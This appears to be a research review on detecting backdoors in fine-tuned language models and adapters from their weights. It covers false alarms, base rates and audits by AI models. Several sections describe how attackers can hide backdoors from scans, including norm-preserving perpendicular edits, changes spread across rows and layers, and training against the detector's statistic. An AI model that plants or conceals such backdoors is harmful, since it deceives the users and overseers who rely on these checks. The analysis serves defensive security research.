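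The 14 models contain only six triggers, because Khilar trained several models with each one. All six triggers are two-word prefixes with a colon, and all the models learned to answer questions about capital cities. The training data also included decoys, phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. The decoys make the test harder in one way, since a method that only detects unusual prefixes could return a decoy instead of the trigger.

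The decoys may make the test easier in another way. Each trigger word also occurs in two decoys, while most of the other decoy words occur in only one phrase, so the trigger words were probably the most frequent of the unusual words. In development tests with six other triggers, Khilar tried a comparison model that accounted for the prefixes. With it, the method recovered four of the six triggers, down from all six, and a decoy word ranked first in both misses. The method clearly finds words that fine-tuning affected unusually, but the evidence that it separates harmful words from harmless ones is weaker.

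An outlier also doesn't show that a backdoor works. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack success rate was still 0.97, so the scan had found a trace of the trigger but not what makes the backdoor work. In one Qwen model, the trigger still ranked first after later training had destroyed the backdoor.

### False alarms from a different learning rate

The same scores can be used for the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar compares the suspect model's highest z-score with the highest from any held-out clean model. The threshold comes from real models, so this test doesn't rely on the normal distribution.

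At first, every clean model in this test had the same training recipe. Khilar then trained new clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which is about as harmless a difference as two fine-tunes can have. The scan wrongly flagged two of them, which scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold.

A likely explanation is that clean fine-tunes share many changes, which cancel when the scan subtracts one model from another, but only if the changes are of similar size. Suppose clean training at the usual rate changes some quantity by about 1.00, give or take 0.05. Two models trained this way differ by roughly 0.05. Training a clean model at a lower rate might change the quantity by only 0.25, so that model would differ from the others by about 0.75, far outside the baseline.

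Khilar fixes this by rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before subtracting. In the example, the 0.25 becomes about 1.00 and the gap disappears. With this correction, the scan flagged none of six clean models, compared with two of six before, and still flagged every backdoored model in the test.

The repair supports the case for scanning, because a false alarm had an identifiable cause and a simple fix. But Khilar discovered the problem only by trying a second recipe. Fine-tunes also differ in their data, length, optimiser, LoRA rank and choice of layers, and rescaling corrects only for size. Six clean models are also a very small sample, since a detector that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would still flag none out of six about one time in 20.

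Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, found a similar regularity in FaceNet, a face-recognition network. They fine-tuned copies of the network, reduced the last large layer of 18 clean copies to a set of vectors, and modeled the vectors' positions with a mixture of normal distributions. The best-fitting mixture they tried had exactly as many components as the layer has vectors. This suggests that each vector ended up in nearly the same place in every clean copy, much as each token has its own typical score in Khilar's fine-tunes.

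Unnervik and Marcel then scored 12 other clean networks and 22 backdoored ones, and every clean network looked more normal than every backdoored one. But all the clean networks came from the same pretrained model and the same photo collection. They differed mainly in the random numbers used in training and in which photos were set aside for testing, so the results provide little evidence about clean networks trained on other data. Unnervik and Marcel also showed only that a perfect threshold existed, without fixing one in advance. They acknowledge that training enough clean networks can take substantial resources, that the number required is hard to estimate, and that in practice the defender wouldn't know which layer to examine.

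### An honest fine-tune with nearly the same score

The critics' strongest evidence is a small control experiment. Tanveer compared a benign LoRA adaptation with the two backdoored Llama-3.2-3B models whose embeddings had not changed. One of these models had been edited directly, and the other had been trained with a poisoned LoRA adapter that had the same settings as the benign one. Tanveer measured each row's shift against the other rows in the same matrix.

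| Model | Matrices changed | Largest row z-score | Flagged by the weight rule | Target text in 39 test outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 3 | 20.43 | Yes | 0 |
| Poisoned LoRA | 196 | 14.64 | Yes | 31 |
| Benign LoRA | 196 | 14.08 | Yes | Not reported |

If clean shifts followed a normal distribution, the chance of a row scoring 14.08 or higher would be less than one in 10⁴⁴. The benign model had such a row, so the normal distribution can't be used to set thresholds for this statistic. Raising the threshold wouldn't help much, because only a value between 14.08 and 14.64 would separate the two LoRA models, and there is no reason to expect that value to work for a third model.

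The poisoned adapter was trained on 2,599 examples and the benign one on 1,299, both for three epochs, so the small gap between their scores might reflect the amount of training as much as the poison. The comparison also includes only one benign model. Tanveer says this counterexample does not establish how often benign fine-tunes would be flagged, or that every weight-based classifier would fail.

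The result is mainly evidence against comparing rows within a matrix, since an honest LoRA adapter moves some rows far more than others and will therefore produce high scores. Khilar's method would compare each token's score with its scores in other honest fine-tunes, and the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would use the shape of the change instead of its size. Either might separate Tanveer's two LoRA models, but neither has a published result on them. Until someone runs that test, it is unclear whether the two models are hard to tell apart or the row scan was unsuited to the task.

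A behavioural test did reveal the poisoned adapter. Tanveer sampled 39 outputs with varied settings, and 31 contained the attacker's target phrase, though none contained the trigger. The same test found nothing in the directly edited model, which had the highest row z-score of the three. There is no behavioural result for the benign adapter, so the comparison is incomplete.

### A panel of 22 models in which none was cleared

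Tanveer also built a scanner that labels a model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean" without needing a reference checkpoint. The scanner picks out rare and special tokens and looks for unusual internal values when the model processes them. It also inserts these tokens into chat prompts and checks the resulting text for requests to run programs, download files and the like. It never carries out these requests.

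| Actual status | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

All four "backdoored" verdicts were based on the models' behaviour. In one modified Phi-4-mini, a special token led to a request to open Notepad, and in a modified Llama-3.1-8B, six different tokens led to requests for the calculator. Under the scanner's rules, abnormal weights alone can't produce the strongest verdict, and most of the panel's scans skipped the comparison with reference weights. The four correct verdicts therefore support running a model on unusual tokens, but not scanning its weights.

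The rule also depends on what the backdoor does. Tanveer made a GPT-2 model with a working backdoor whose output was not a request for an action. One of the model's rows had a z-score of 16.95, yet the scanner labeled the model only "suspicious", as it did every clean model.

An earlier panel with five clean models helps explain why the scanner cleared none. Four of the five had anomalies in rare or special tokens, and the fifth had unusual internal values, but none produced a suspicious action. Land and Bartolo found under-trained rows for rare and special tokens in clean models, so a scanner that looks there for unusual responses is likely to find some. This scanner had no baseline for how such tokens normally behave, so it had no basis for dismissing the anomalies.

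The scanner rated every clean model "suspicious", but that verdict meant only that a person should look further, and no clean model got the strongest verdict, so the panel does not show a false alarm rate of 100%. Still, a scanner that sends every clean model to a person saves little work for someone deciding which models to admit. The counts may also overstate the scanner's accuracy, because Tanveer had refined its rules on these same models after earlier versions raised false alarms, one of them over a harmless tutorial on text encoding. Several of the five backdoored models were also variants of one another.

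### What would settle the dispute

The detector still needs to be tested on a large, varied set of honest fine-tunes that were not used to design it. Tanveer similarly calls for testing on held-out models from independent sources, including legitimate adaptations.

The size of the set determines how low a false alarm rate it can establish. If a detector flags none of n independent honest models, the highest false alarm rate r that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

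(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For the 12 clean networks in the face-recognition study, r would be 22% even if the threshold had been fixed in advance. Getting r below 1% would take 299 clean models with no false alarms. Training the same recipe 299 times with different random seeds wouldn't provide 299 independent tests, as the learning-rate problem shows.

Variety is therefore as important as size. The set would need full fine-tunes and LoRA adapters at several learning rates and ranks, trained by different people for different purposes. It should also include the cases most likely to be mistaken for tampering, such as added vocabulary, newly trained special tokens and narrow fine-tunes that teach one fixed response to one kind of input. For example, a customer-service model trained to answer a product code with the same sentence every time has learned a rule much like a backdoor.

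The test would also need matched pairs, each with a poisoned and a clean model that have the same base, amount of data, number of steps and learning rate. Otherwise a detector might be measuring the amount of training instead of tampering, as could have happened in Tanveer's comparison. The designers would have to fix the statistic and the threshold before seeing any of the models, and publish the scores of all the clean models so that others could see how far they overlap with the scores of the poisoned ones.

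If a detector kept its false alarms below 1% on such a set and still caught most of the matched backdoors, the critics' argument from normal variation would be wrong for that base model and kind of attack. If the scores of clean and backdoored models overlapped, with values as close as 14.08 and 14.64, no threshold would reliably separate the two groups.

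## Whether an attacker can stay below the threshold

Even a scan that tolerates normal variation may fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows which statistic the defender computes and tries to keep it within its usual range. Defenders should expect such attackers, because most scanning methods are public. The proofs that undetectable backdoors exist don't cover ordinary fine-tuned language models, so the evidence for those models consists of geometric arguments and a few experiments.

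### Changes that barely affect a norm

When someone adds a change of length d to a row of norm r, the new norm depends on the angle φ between the change and the row:

new norm = √(r² + d² + 2rd cos φ)

Suppose an attacker moves a row of norm 1 by 0.3 at right angles to itself. The new norm is √1.09, or about 1.044. If clean rows have an average norm of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the z-score is 0.044 / 0.05, or about 0.9, which is too low to stand out. A reference scan subtracts the original row and measures the full 0.3. If clean training shifts rows by an average of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, as in the first worked example, the z-score is 25.

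Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the attacker doesn't have to arrange the right angle. For rows of 2,560 entries, like Phi-2's, the cosine between two such directions is typically about 0.02.

Small changes are even harder for a norm scan to detect, because a change of size d perpendicular to a row of norm r lengthens the row by only about d²/(2r). For a row of norm 1, a shift of 0.1 raises the norm to 1.005 and gives a z-score of 0.1, about a ninth of the score for a shift three times as large. The reference scan still gives the row with the 0.1 shift a z-score of 5.

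A defender with a reference checkpoint should therefore measure the difference between each row and its reference version rather than compare their norms. Without a reference checkpoint, a norm scan that finds no outliers rules out only changes that make a row much longer or shorter. It can miss a large change if the attacker restores the row's original norm, as Yang and colleagues did with their trigger row.

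Zhang and colleagues tested their shift-based repair, E-PUR, against an attacker who tried to evade it by keeping the weights in the trigger's row small. Before any repair, the backdoor worked on every triggered input. After Fine-mixing and E-PUR, it worked on 21.85% of SST-2 inputs and 32.48% of QNLI inputs, compared with 14.19% and 21.77% for an ordinary trigger word. The defence was somewhat less effective against this attacker, but the comparison isn't exact because Zhang and colleagues required higher accuracy from the repaired models in this test, which can mean keeping more of the suspect weights.

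### Dividing a change among many rows

An attacker facing a reference scan can spread a change over many rows so that each row changes less. Dividing a change of total size 0.3 equally among 100 rows shifts each row by 0.3 / √100, or 0.03. That is less than the 0.05 that clean training produces in the example, so a scan for unusual rows would find nothing.

The change may still be visible in the singular values. If all 100 rows shift in the same direction, the largest singular value of the change is 0.3, the same as if a single row had shifted by 0.3. To lower it, the attacker also has to spread the shifts across several directions.

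There is a limit to how far this can go, because the change must have an effect when the trigger appears. If the trigger brings a vector x to a matrix, the change alters the matrix's output by ΔWx, and

‖ΔWx‖ ≤ σ₁‖x‖

To produce an effect of a given size, an edit to a weight matrix needs a largest singular value of at least that size divided by the norm of the input x. But this limit applies to each matrix separately. If 30 layers each contribute a thirtieth of the effect, each edit needs only a thirtieth of the singular value, which may be well within normal variation.

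Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues predict that spreading a malicious adapter's change over more matrices and directions would make the backdoor less effective, but they did not test an attacker who does this.

A defender can respond by combining evidence from many layers. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with a monitor that tracks a model's internal values as it runs. An attacker who knew the whole method could easily suppress the signal at one fixed layer but had much more trouble suppressing it at all layers together. At the strongest setting, 16.5% of triggered inputs got past the monitor for one kind of backdoor and 4% for another. The monitor was set to flag about 10% of ordinary inputs, which is a high false alarm rate. These figures don't carry over to weight scans, but they support combining layers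 instead of relying on one.

### Nine constrained edits

Tanveer tried to insert backdoors while keeping the weight changes inconspicuous. Some runs capped row z-scores at 2.99, just under the scanner's threshold of 3. Others spread the change over more rows, discouraged it from concentrating in one singular direction, or combined constraints. None of the nine completed runs produced the exact target output.

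| Model | Result without the constraint | What was constrained | Constrained runs | Exact target outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Worked after 300 steps | Spread, concentration, combination | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Worked after 725 steps | Spread, concentration, combination | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Worked after 1,144 steps | Row z-score | 1 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Worked only with larger edits | Row z-score | 1 | 0 |
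| Qwen2.5-7B | Failed after 5,000 steps | Row z-score | 1 | 0 |

The Phi-2 runs had 2,000 steps each and the others 5,000, several times what the successful unconstrained runs on Phi-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B had needed. This is some evidence that the constraints made the attack harder. But a harder search may need far more steps than that, and an attacker preparing a model for release could run them.

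The comparison has other weaknesses. The unconstrained results come from separate runs that Tanveer selected as baselines, so the constraint may not be the only difference within each pair. The constrained attack's failure on Qwen2.5-7B is uninformative because the unconstrained attack failed on that model too. The choice of trigger also affects whether an attack works. In an unconstrained test on Gemma-2-2B, three triggers worked and a fourth failed with the same edit size and budget.

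Each recorded score is the best reached at any point in a run, and a score of 1 means an exact target output. On Llama-3.2-3B, all three constrained runs scored 0.000261190, and two of the three Phi-2 runs also match each other to the last digit. Most likely, these runs reached their best score at or near the start and then made no progress. If so, they show only that this search procedure couldn't work under these constraints, not that no working backdoor satisfies them.

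Limiting the z-score is also unusually restrictive for a small edit. If only a share p of a matrix's rows move, the highest z-score among the rows is at least

√(1/p − 1)

When only one row moves, this gives the √(N − 1) from the Phi-2 example. To score below 3, an attacker who edits an otherwise unchanged matrix must move more than a tenth of its rows. In a full fine-tune, training has usually already moved far more than that, so the nine failures are weak evidence about attackers who hide a backdoor in a real fine-tune.

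Even if the same attack failed in nine out of nine independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers who know which statistic the scan uses can check each attempt privately and publish only one that passes.

### An edit that leaves activations almost unchanged

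Tanveer also checked an edit designed to leave the model's activations (its internal values) almost unchanged on ordinary inputs. The activations changed by only about 0.00008 on a normalised scale, but one row had a z-score of 31.9, and the edit was concentrated entirely in one singular direction.

These results are compatible because a large weight change can have no effect on most inputs. A change with one singular direction, σuvᵀ, alters the output for an input x by

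σ(v · x)u

If x is perpendicular to v, the effect is zero however large σ is. An attacker can therefore hide a change from tests on ordinary text by choosing a v perpendicular to the x vectors that such text produces. Subtracting the reference checkpoint still reveals the full size of the change.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that attacks on image models left prominent traces in the weights even when they were designed to hide in the inputs or internal features. Limiting the weight changes reduced those traces.

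Tanveer checked only one edit, whose designer was trying to preserve activations, not to lower the row score. The result shows that an edit that evades a behavioural check doesn't necessarily evade a reference scan. Tanveer doesn't claim that scans catch every edit of this type. The benign adapter in the earlier comparison scored a little under half as high as this edit.

### The cost of fooling a trained classifier

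*PEFTGuard* (2024) provides a better measure of what evasion requires. Its detector is a classifier trained on the weights of clean and backdoored adapters. In the adaptive test, the attacker trained a copy of the detector on the same data with the same settings, then used the copy to adjust backdoored Llama-2-7B adapters, which classified film reviews, until they looked clean.

Targeted changes fooled the detector, but random changes never did, even when they were large enough to damage the model. The table shows one method at increasing strength.

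| Backdoored adapters that passed as clean | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no changes) | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 16% | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| 65% | 79.1% | 97.1% |
| 100% | 45.5% | 96.9% |

The paper concludes that evasion significantly degrades the model's overall performance. In these tests, evasion made the backdoor much less reliable but hardly changed accuracy on ordinary reviews, so a user would see no sign that anything was wrong. Other methods did reduce accuracy, in one case to 83.4% when every adapter passed the scan.

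The average of 45.5% may also overstate how much the attacker loses by staying below the threshold. The paper gives a spread of 0.481 around it. If that is a standard deviation across adapters, it is close to the largest value possible for this average, 0.498. In that case, in most adapters the backdoor must have worked either almost every time or hardly at all. An attacker could test the adapters and publish one in which it still worked.

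Adjusting a finished adapter may also do more damage to it than training a backdoor to evade the detector from the start, because training can compensate for any damage as it goes.

### Khilar's attacks on the author's own detector

Khilar tested that kind of training and several simpler evasions. A test counts as a successful detection only if the one token the detector reports belongs to the trigger.

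| What the attacker did | Triggers found |
|---|---|
| Nothing to avoid detection | 14 of 14 |
| Left some scanned layers untouched | 12 of 14 |
| Disguised the untouched layers with harmless training | 10 of 12 |
| Filled the untouched layers with substitute changes | 12 of 16 |
| Used a quarter or double the usual learning rate | 4 of 4 |
| Kept the backdoor outside the scanned layers and disguised those layers | 0 of 16 |
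| Trained against the statistic | 0 of 8 |

The detector did well against attackers who only partly avoided the scanned layers, because enough of the backdoor's trace remained in the scanned layers they did change. These results aren't independent, though. On SmolLM2-360M, every miss in the three tests involving untouched layers came from the same two models, both with the trigger "Pelican dossier:". The disguised models were also altered versions of the same backdoored models, so they add less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

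Keeping the backdoor entirely outside the scanned layers defeated the detector every time. All eight backdoors kept working perfectly with one kind of disguise, but with another, four stopped working and the average attack success rate fell to 77%. The first disguise looked less like real training, so a separate check on the shape of the weight change might catch it.

Training against the statistic weakened the case for scanning more. The attacker constrained the trigger's score during training, using four constraint strengths for each of two triggers. The detector named the wrong token in all eight models. The attack success rate stayed at 100% and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%, the same as without the constraint. Keeping the clean fine-tunes secret wouldn't have helped the defender, because the attacker needed only the public base model.

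Khilar calls this the most serious result in the paper. The evidence is limited to one small model and one artificial task, with a single training run for each combination of trigger and constraint strength. Suppression also didn't increase steadily with constraint strength, so the experiment doesn't establish how strong the constraint must be. These limits matter less here than in Tanveer's experiments, because one successful attack is enough to show that this detector can be evaded without a tradeoff, whereas a few failed attacks can't show that evasion is impossible.

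The attacks stopped the detector from identifying the trigger, but they may not have kept the models below the threshold of Khilar's simpler test, which only checks whether a model has a backdoor. A model could score suspiciously high even if its highest-scoring token isn't part of the trigger. Khilar says the simpler test flags every backdoor in the paper, but gives no separate scores for the eight models trained against the statistic. Those scores would show whether the attacker had hidden the backdoor or only its trigger.

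### Rules that let the attacker steer the scan

A scanner has to decide which layers to read. Khilar found that rules that pick the layers where the suspect model has changed most give the attacker a way to control the scan.

The simplest rule skipped unchanged layers and examined the earliest changed ones. It found the trigger in six of eight models where the attacker had left some layers unchanged. When the attacker disguised those layers with harmless changes, the rule selected them and found none of ten triggers.

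Khilar then tried skipping any layer whose change was small compared with the same layer in clean fine-tunes. Substitute changes of normal size defeated this rule in all eight models tested. The rule also failed without deliberate evasion, because in models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, every layer fell below the cutoff, leaving nothing to scan. Another flaw was that the cutoff was 0.8 times the smallest value in the clean set, so adding clean models could loosen the rule but never tighten it.

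A third rule compared each layer's change with the changes in the suspect model's other layers. The paper's abstract lists this rule among those that attacks broke, but in the detailed account the rule had not yet failed. It found the trigger in all four test models at every level of disguise, but the closest disguise came within about 4% of the cutoff, and Khilar expects a longer one to cross it.

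Khilar concludes that a detector should use as little information from the suspect model as possible when choosing which layers to read. The final detector reads a fixed set of layers and makes an exception only for unchanged layers, where the statistic is undefined. An attacker can still put the backdoor in layers outside the set, as the 16 failures show. Khilar chose the set after seeing where the signal went in some of the earlier attacks, so the detector's success against those attacks isn't an independent test.

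Scanning more layers does not always expose a backdoor outside the usual layers. In one such model, a scan of the right few layers ranked the trigger first, but a scan of a much wider range missed it. Tokens are ranked by their highest score in any layer, so a noisy layer can push an irrelevant token above the trigger.

### Evidence that remained at single sites

The same weakness affected the models trained against the statistic. In all eight, the trigger still ranked first in at least one site (Khilar's term for the attention or feed-forward part of a layer), but another token scored higher at a different site. In the combined ranking, one of the two triggers stayed between second and eighth place, while the other fell to between 161st and 863rd.

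An obvious fix is to report the top token from each site. Khilar says that a list of ten tokens, one per site, would have included the trigger in all eight models. This is doubtful for one trigger, because the site where Khilar says it ranked first is not among the ten that the standard scan reads. The approach also needs a measured false alarm rate, because every clean model would produce ten tokens too. An attacker who knew about the list could train against it.

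Khilar tested another repair, which divided each site's scores by the highest score that a clean model produces there. This reduced the ordinary triggers found from eight of eight to three. The adjustment had looked reasonable because the clean maximums ranged from 0.9 to 14.7, but sites that change a lot during training tend to have both high noise and a strong trigger signal, so the division removes much of both.

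Traces of the tampering survive in the weights, but they don't yet give the defender reliable evidence, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which site's traces to trust.

### A fair test of evasion

A decisive experiment would fix the attacker's budget, the detector and its threshold in advance. Tanveer recommends setting such budgets beforehand and recording every failed or incomplete attempt. Khilar says the final detector should be tested against attacks designed after it was finished, but hasn't run that test or tried combining the two evasions that worked.

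A test should give the attacker full knowledge of the detection method and many attempts. Testers should pair each attack that is constrained to stay below the threshold with an unconstrained one that uses the same model, trigger, data and budget, so that they can tell whether the constraint caused a failure. They should also use several triggers and random seeds, because both can affect whether an attack works.

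The models should also be much larger. Khilar's models had at most half a billion parameters. Only one of Tanveer's constrained runs used a model with 20.9 billion parameters, and its search may never have made progress.

Finally, the test has to measure how much evading the scan reduces attack success and ordinary accuracy, and how much computing time and how many attempts it takes. The figures for individual models matter more than the averages, because an attacker can choose which model to publish. If even one model passes with normal accuracy and a backdoor that almost always works, the scan offers little protection against someone who understands it. The scan would be much more useful if even the best of several hundred attempts to evade it produced a backdoor that rarely worked.

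## Whether a scan can decide if a large model is safe to use

To decide from a scan's score whether to run a downloaded model, a user needs a threshold that works for that model, some idea of how common tampering is, and a plan for handling high scores. Most published tests used small models, so they offer little help in setting thresholds for large ones.

### Adapter scans on larger models

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, by Travis Lelle, has the clearest measurements of the effect of size. Its adapters turn a language model into a filter that labels each prompt as harmless or as a prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions. Lelle poisoned some of the adapters so that an injection would pass as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". On Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made the trigger work every time,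 and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%.

Each Qwen adapter changes 196 matrices. For each matrix, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of the change by the square root of the number of entries:

size of change = ‖BA‖ / √(rows × columns)

This is the typical change in a single entry, so it can be compared across matrices of different shapes. Lelle then summarised the sizes for each adapter in 19 ways, including their average and standard deviation. The standard deviation worked best at 1.5 billion parameters. In units of 10⁻⁴, it ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 in clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 in poisoned ones. Computing it takes less than a second without a GPU.

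The table gives the AUC of both statistics on three base models.

| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Standard deviation of sizes | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

The AUC is the share of clean-poisoned pairs in which the poisoned adapter has the higher value. At 7 billion parameters, four clean and 19 poisoned adapters make 76 pairs. The poisoned adapter had the higher standard deviation in 49 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.645. Guessing would get about 38 pairs right. The best of the 19 statistics reached an AUC of only 0.697, and a threshold that flagged no clean adapter would have caught nine of the 19 poisoned ones.

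Most of the drop comes from the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting values and the order of its training examples. At 1.5 billion parameters, poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. At 7 billion, poisoning raised it by about a quarter of that standard deviation, so changing the seed could shift the statistic more than adding the backdoor. Training more clean adapters wouldn't solve this, since it would only give a more precise estimate of how much clean and poisoned adapters overlap.

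The 7-billion-parameter test was harder in one respect, because nine of its poisoned adapters were trained on seven or fewer poisoned examples. With only three examples, the trigger worked 6% of the time. But weak backdoors can't fully explain the scan's results, because adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had the same average score as the clean ones, even though the trigger worked 96% of the time. The larger model also learned the backdoor from fewer examples, which may be why the backdoor left a smaller trace.

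In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues found that weight scans get worse as models get larger, but Lelle's later result doesn't fit that pattern. In a discussion of *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* on Hugging Face, Lelle reports that the AUC is back at 1.000 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and suspects a peculiarity of 7-billion-parameter models. This is hardly better for a defender than a steady decline, because a good result at one size doesn't predict the result at the next.

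The results for the small Llama model are encouraging but weak. With three adapters in each group, a statistic unrelated to tampering would separate the groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Among 19 statistics, one or two perfect scores could be luck.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

A perfect AUC means only that some threshold separates the models in the test. That threshold may fail on other models, as Lelle shows by changing the LoRA rank on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The standard deviation separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly at each of ranks 8, 16 and 32. But the threshold from rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32, because higher-rank adapters make larger changes. This problem is easy to fix because adapters normally come with a settings file that gives the rank, but the defender then needs a set of clean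 adapters for each rank and base model.

Khilar's test for whether a model has a backdoor also has less room for error on models other than SmolLM2-360M, on which Khilar developed it. The lowest-scoring working backdoor scored 2.2 times the threshold on SmolLM2-360M, 1.96 times on GPT-2-medium and 1.34 times on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The Qwen threshold came from a single clean model.

Even the best statistic to use differs between studies. For Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, norms were the weakest features and the concentration of singular values was among the strongest. Lelle found nearly the reverse, with measures of concentration mostly close to chance. Differences between the clean adapters probably explain much of the disagreement. Lelle's all came from one dataset and one training recipe, so little besides poisoning could make the norms differ, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues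 used eight datasets. The studies also examined different matrices. Lelle found the largest changes in the feed-forward part, which the other detector doesn't examine.

One response is to train a single detector on many kinds of adapter, as *Z-PEFT* (2026) does with a mixture of datasets, attacks, adapter types and ranks. Its compact features also describe parts of each attention matrix separately, because a local trace might disappear in an overall summary. The detector separates clean from backdoored adapters almost perfectly when both resemble its training set, and the paper reports strong results on unfamiliar adapters too. Results on unfamiliar adapters are a better test of practical value than high scores on familiar triggers, but they don't cover merged models, in which the adapter is no longer a separate file.

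### A detector that needs no reference checkpoint

For a full model of unclear origin, the most relevant evidence comes from *Lazare, veni foras*, a November 2026 paper by Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft. It studies models in which someone has edited a few neurons of the last feed-forward layer. Each neuron has two rows of weights that read the running vector and one column that writes back to it. The paper's detector needs no reference checkpoint. The test models are large by the standards of this field, and the edited ones are versions of three models with 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters.

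AI agents helped to build the detector, and two of its five features came from studying how a language model recognised edited weights. Both use the norms of a neuron's two rows and its column. One adds the logarithms of these norms and measures how far the sum lies from the layer's median. The other checks whether the same neuron ranks near the top or bottom on all three norms. The other three features detect patterns that this type of edit is known to leave, such as a column that points towards a single token. A logistic regression combines all five features into a probability.

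The researchers trained the detector on about 70% of a set of 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones, then tested it on the rest. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7%). With only the two features that came from the language model, it still flagged 32 edited models but also flagged 10 unedited ones. The detector can therefore work without a reference checkpoint partly because its designers knew what the edit looks like.

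A strength of this test is its clean models, which include pretrained, instruction-tuned and distilled models and are much more varied than a few copies of one fine-tune would be. The edited models are less varied, with 38 versions of each base model, and the random split put close relatives of the test models in the training set. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector only on this family of edits. With 31 clean models, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 26%.

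### What a flag means when tampering is rare

Nobody knows what share of models are tampered with, but suppose it is one in 1,000. Among 100,000 models, 100 would be tampered with and 99,900 would be clean. At the rates that Zeng and colleagues measured, the detector would flag about 91 of the tampered models and about 9,670 of the clean ones, so only about 1 flag in 107 would be correct.

In general, if r is the share of models that are tampered with, t the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of clean models that it flags, then

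share of flags that are correct = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

Catching every tampered model would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.94% to 1.02%. That share depends far more on the false-alarm rate f, which would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct. Confirming a rate that low would take a test on roughly 3,300 varied clean models with no false alarms, and most studies use fewer than 100 clean models.

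The result also depends heavily on r. If a team scans only models that are already suspicious, such as uploads from an account whose name imitates a well-known developer's, perhaps one in ten has been tampered with. About half of the same detector's flags would then be correct. A scan is therefore much more useful for following up a suspicion than for searching a whole collection.

A second, independent check can also raise the odds. Zeng and colleagues had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audit each of the 217 models. The auditors could examine the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but had no reference checkpoint and no hint about the edit.

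| Auditor | Models | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra had one false alarm in 103, so at the assumed rate of tampering, a flag from it alone would be correct about 1 time in 14. If its errors were independent of the five-feature detector's, a model flagged by both would have about a 40% chance of having been tampered with. The errors may not be independent, since a clean model with strange weights could mislead both.

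### What a pass means

The same table is less encouraging about using a scan to clear a model. GPT-6 Astra didn't clear any of the 217 models. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared nearly all the clean models, but it also cleared 47 of the edited ones. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having been tampered with, a "clean" verdict from Claude Opus 5.5 would lower that only to about 1 in 2,300. Tanveer's scanner, like GPT-6 Astra, didn't clear any clean models, rating all 17 in its panel "suspicious".

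A pass from the five-feature detector would lower the chance of tampering more, to about 1 in 10,500, because the detector missed only three of 35 edited models. But this holds only for the type of edit it was trained on. If the detector flags models tampered with in some other way no more often than clean ones, a pass doesn't change the probability of that kind of tampering. An attacker who knows the detector has good reason to choose that kind.

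A scan that correctly rules out tampering does not show that a model is safe. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary training data and that an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger.

### Responding to a flag

The first step with a flagged model is to compare it with its declared base, the model its publisher says it came from. Zeng and colleagues recommend that model hubs also make this comparison. Fine-tuning and conversion to lower precision change weights broadly, whereas the edits they studied make large changes to a few rows and columns. If the flagged weights are identical in the official base model, the flag was probably a false alarm caused by an oddity of that model. If only a few rows differ, somebody has made a targeted edit, and the publisher should be able to explain it. Broad changes don't settle whether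 the model was tampered with, because both ordinary and poisoned fine-tuning produce them.

The declared base model can be wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) describes checks on LoRA adapters from a public hub before combining them, which found one adapter made for a different base model and another whose weight change was effectively empty. The base-model mismatch accounted for a difference of 12.4 percentage points in test results. Neither fault is evidence of malice, but a scan that used the wrong base model as its reference would mostly measure the differences between the two base models. Someone who can't establish the base model can't make the most informative comparison and should require stronger evidence from elsewhere.

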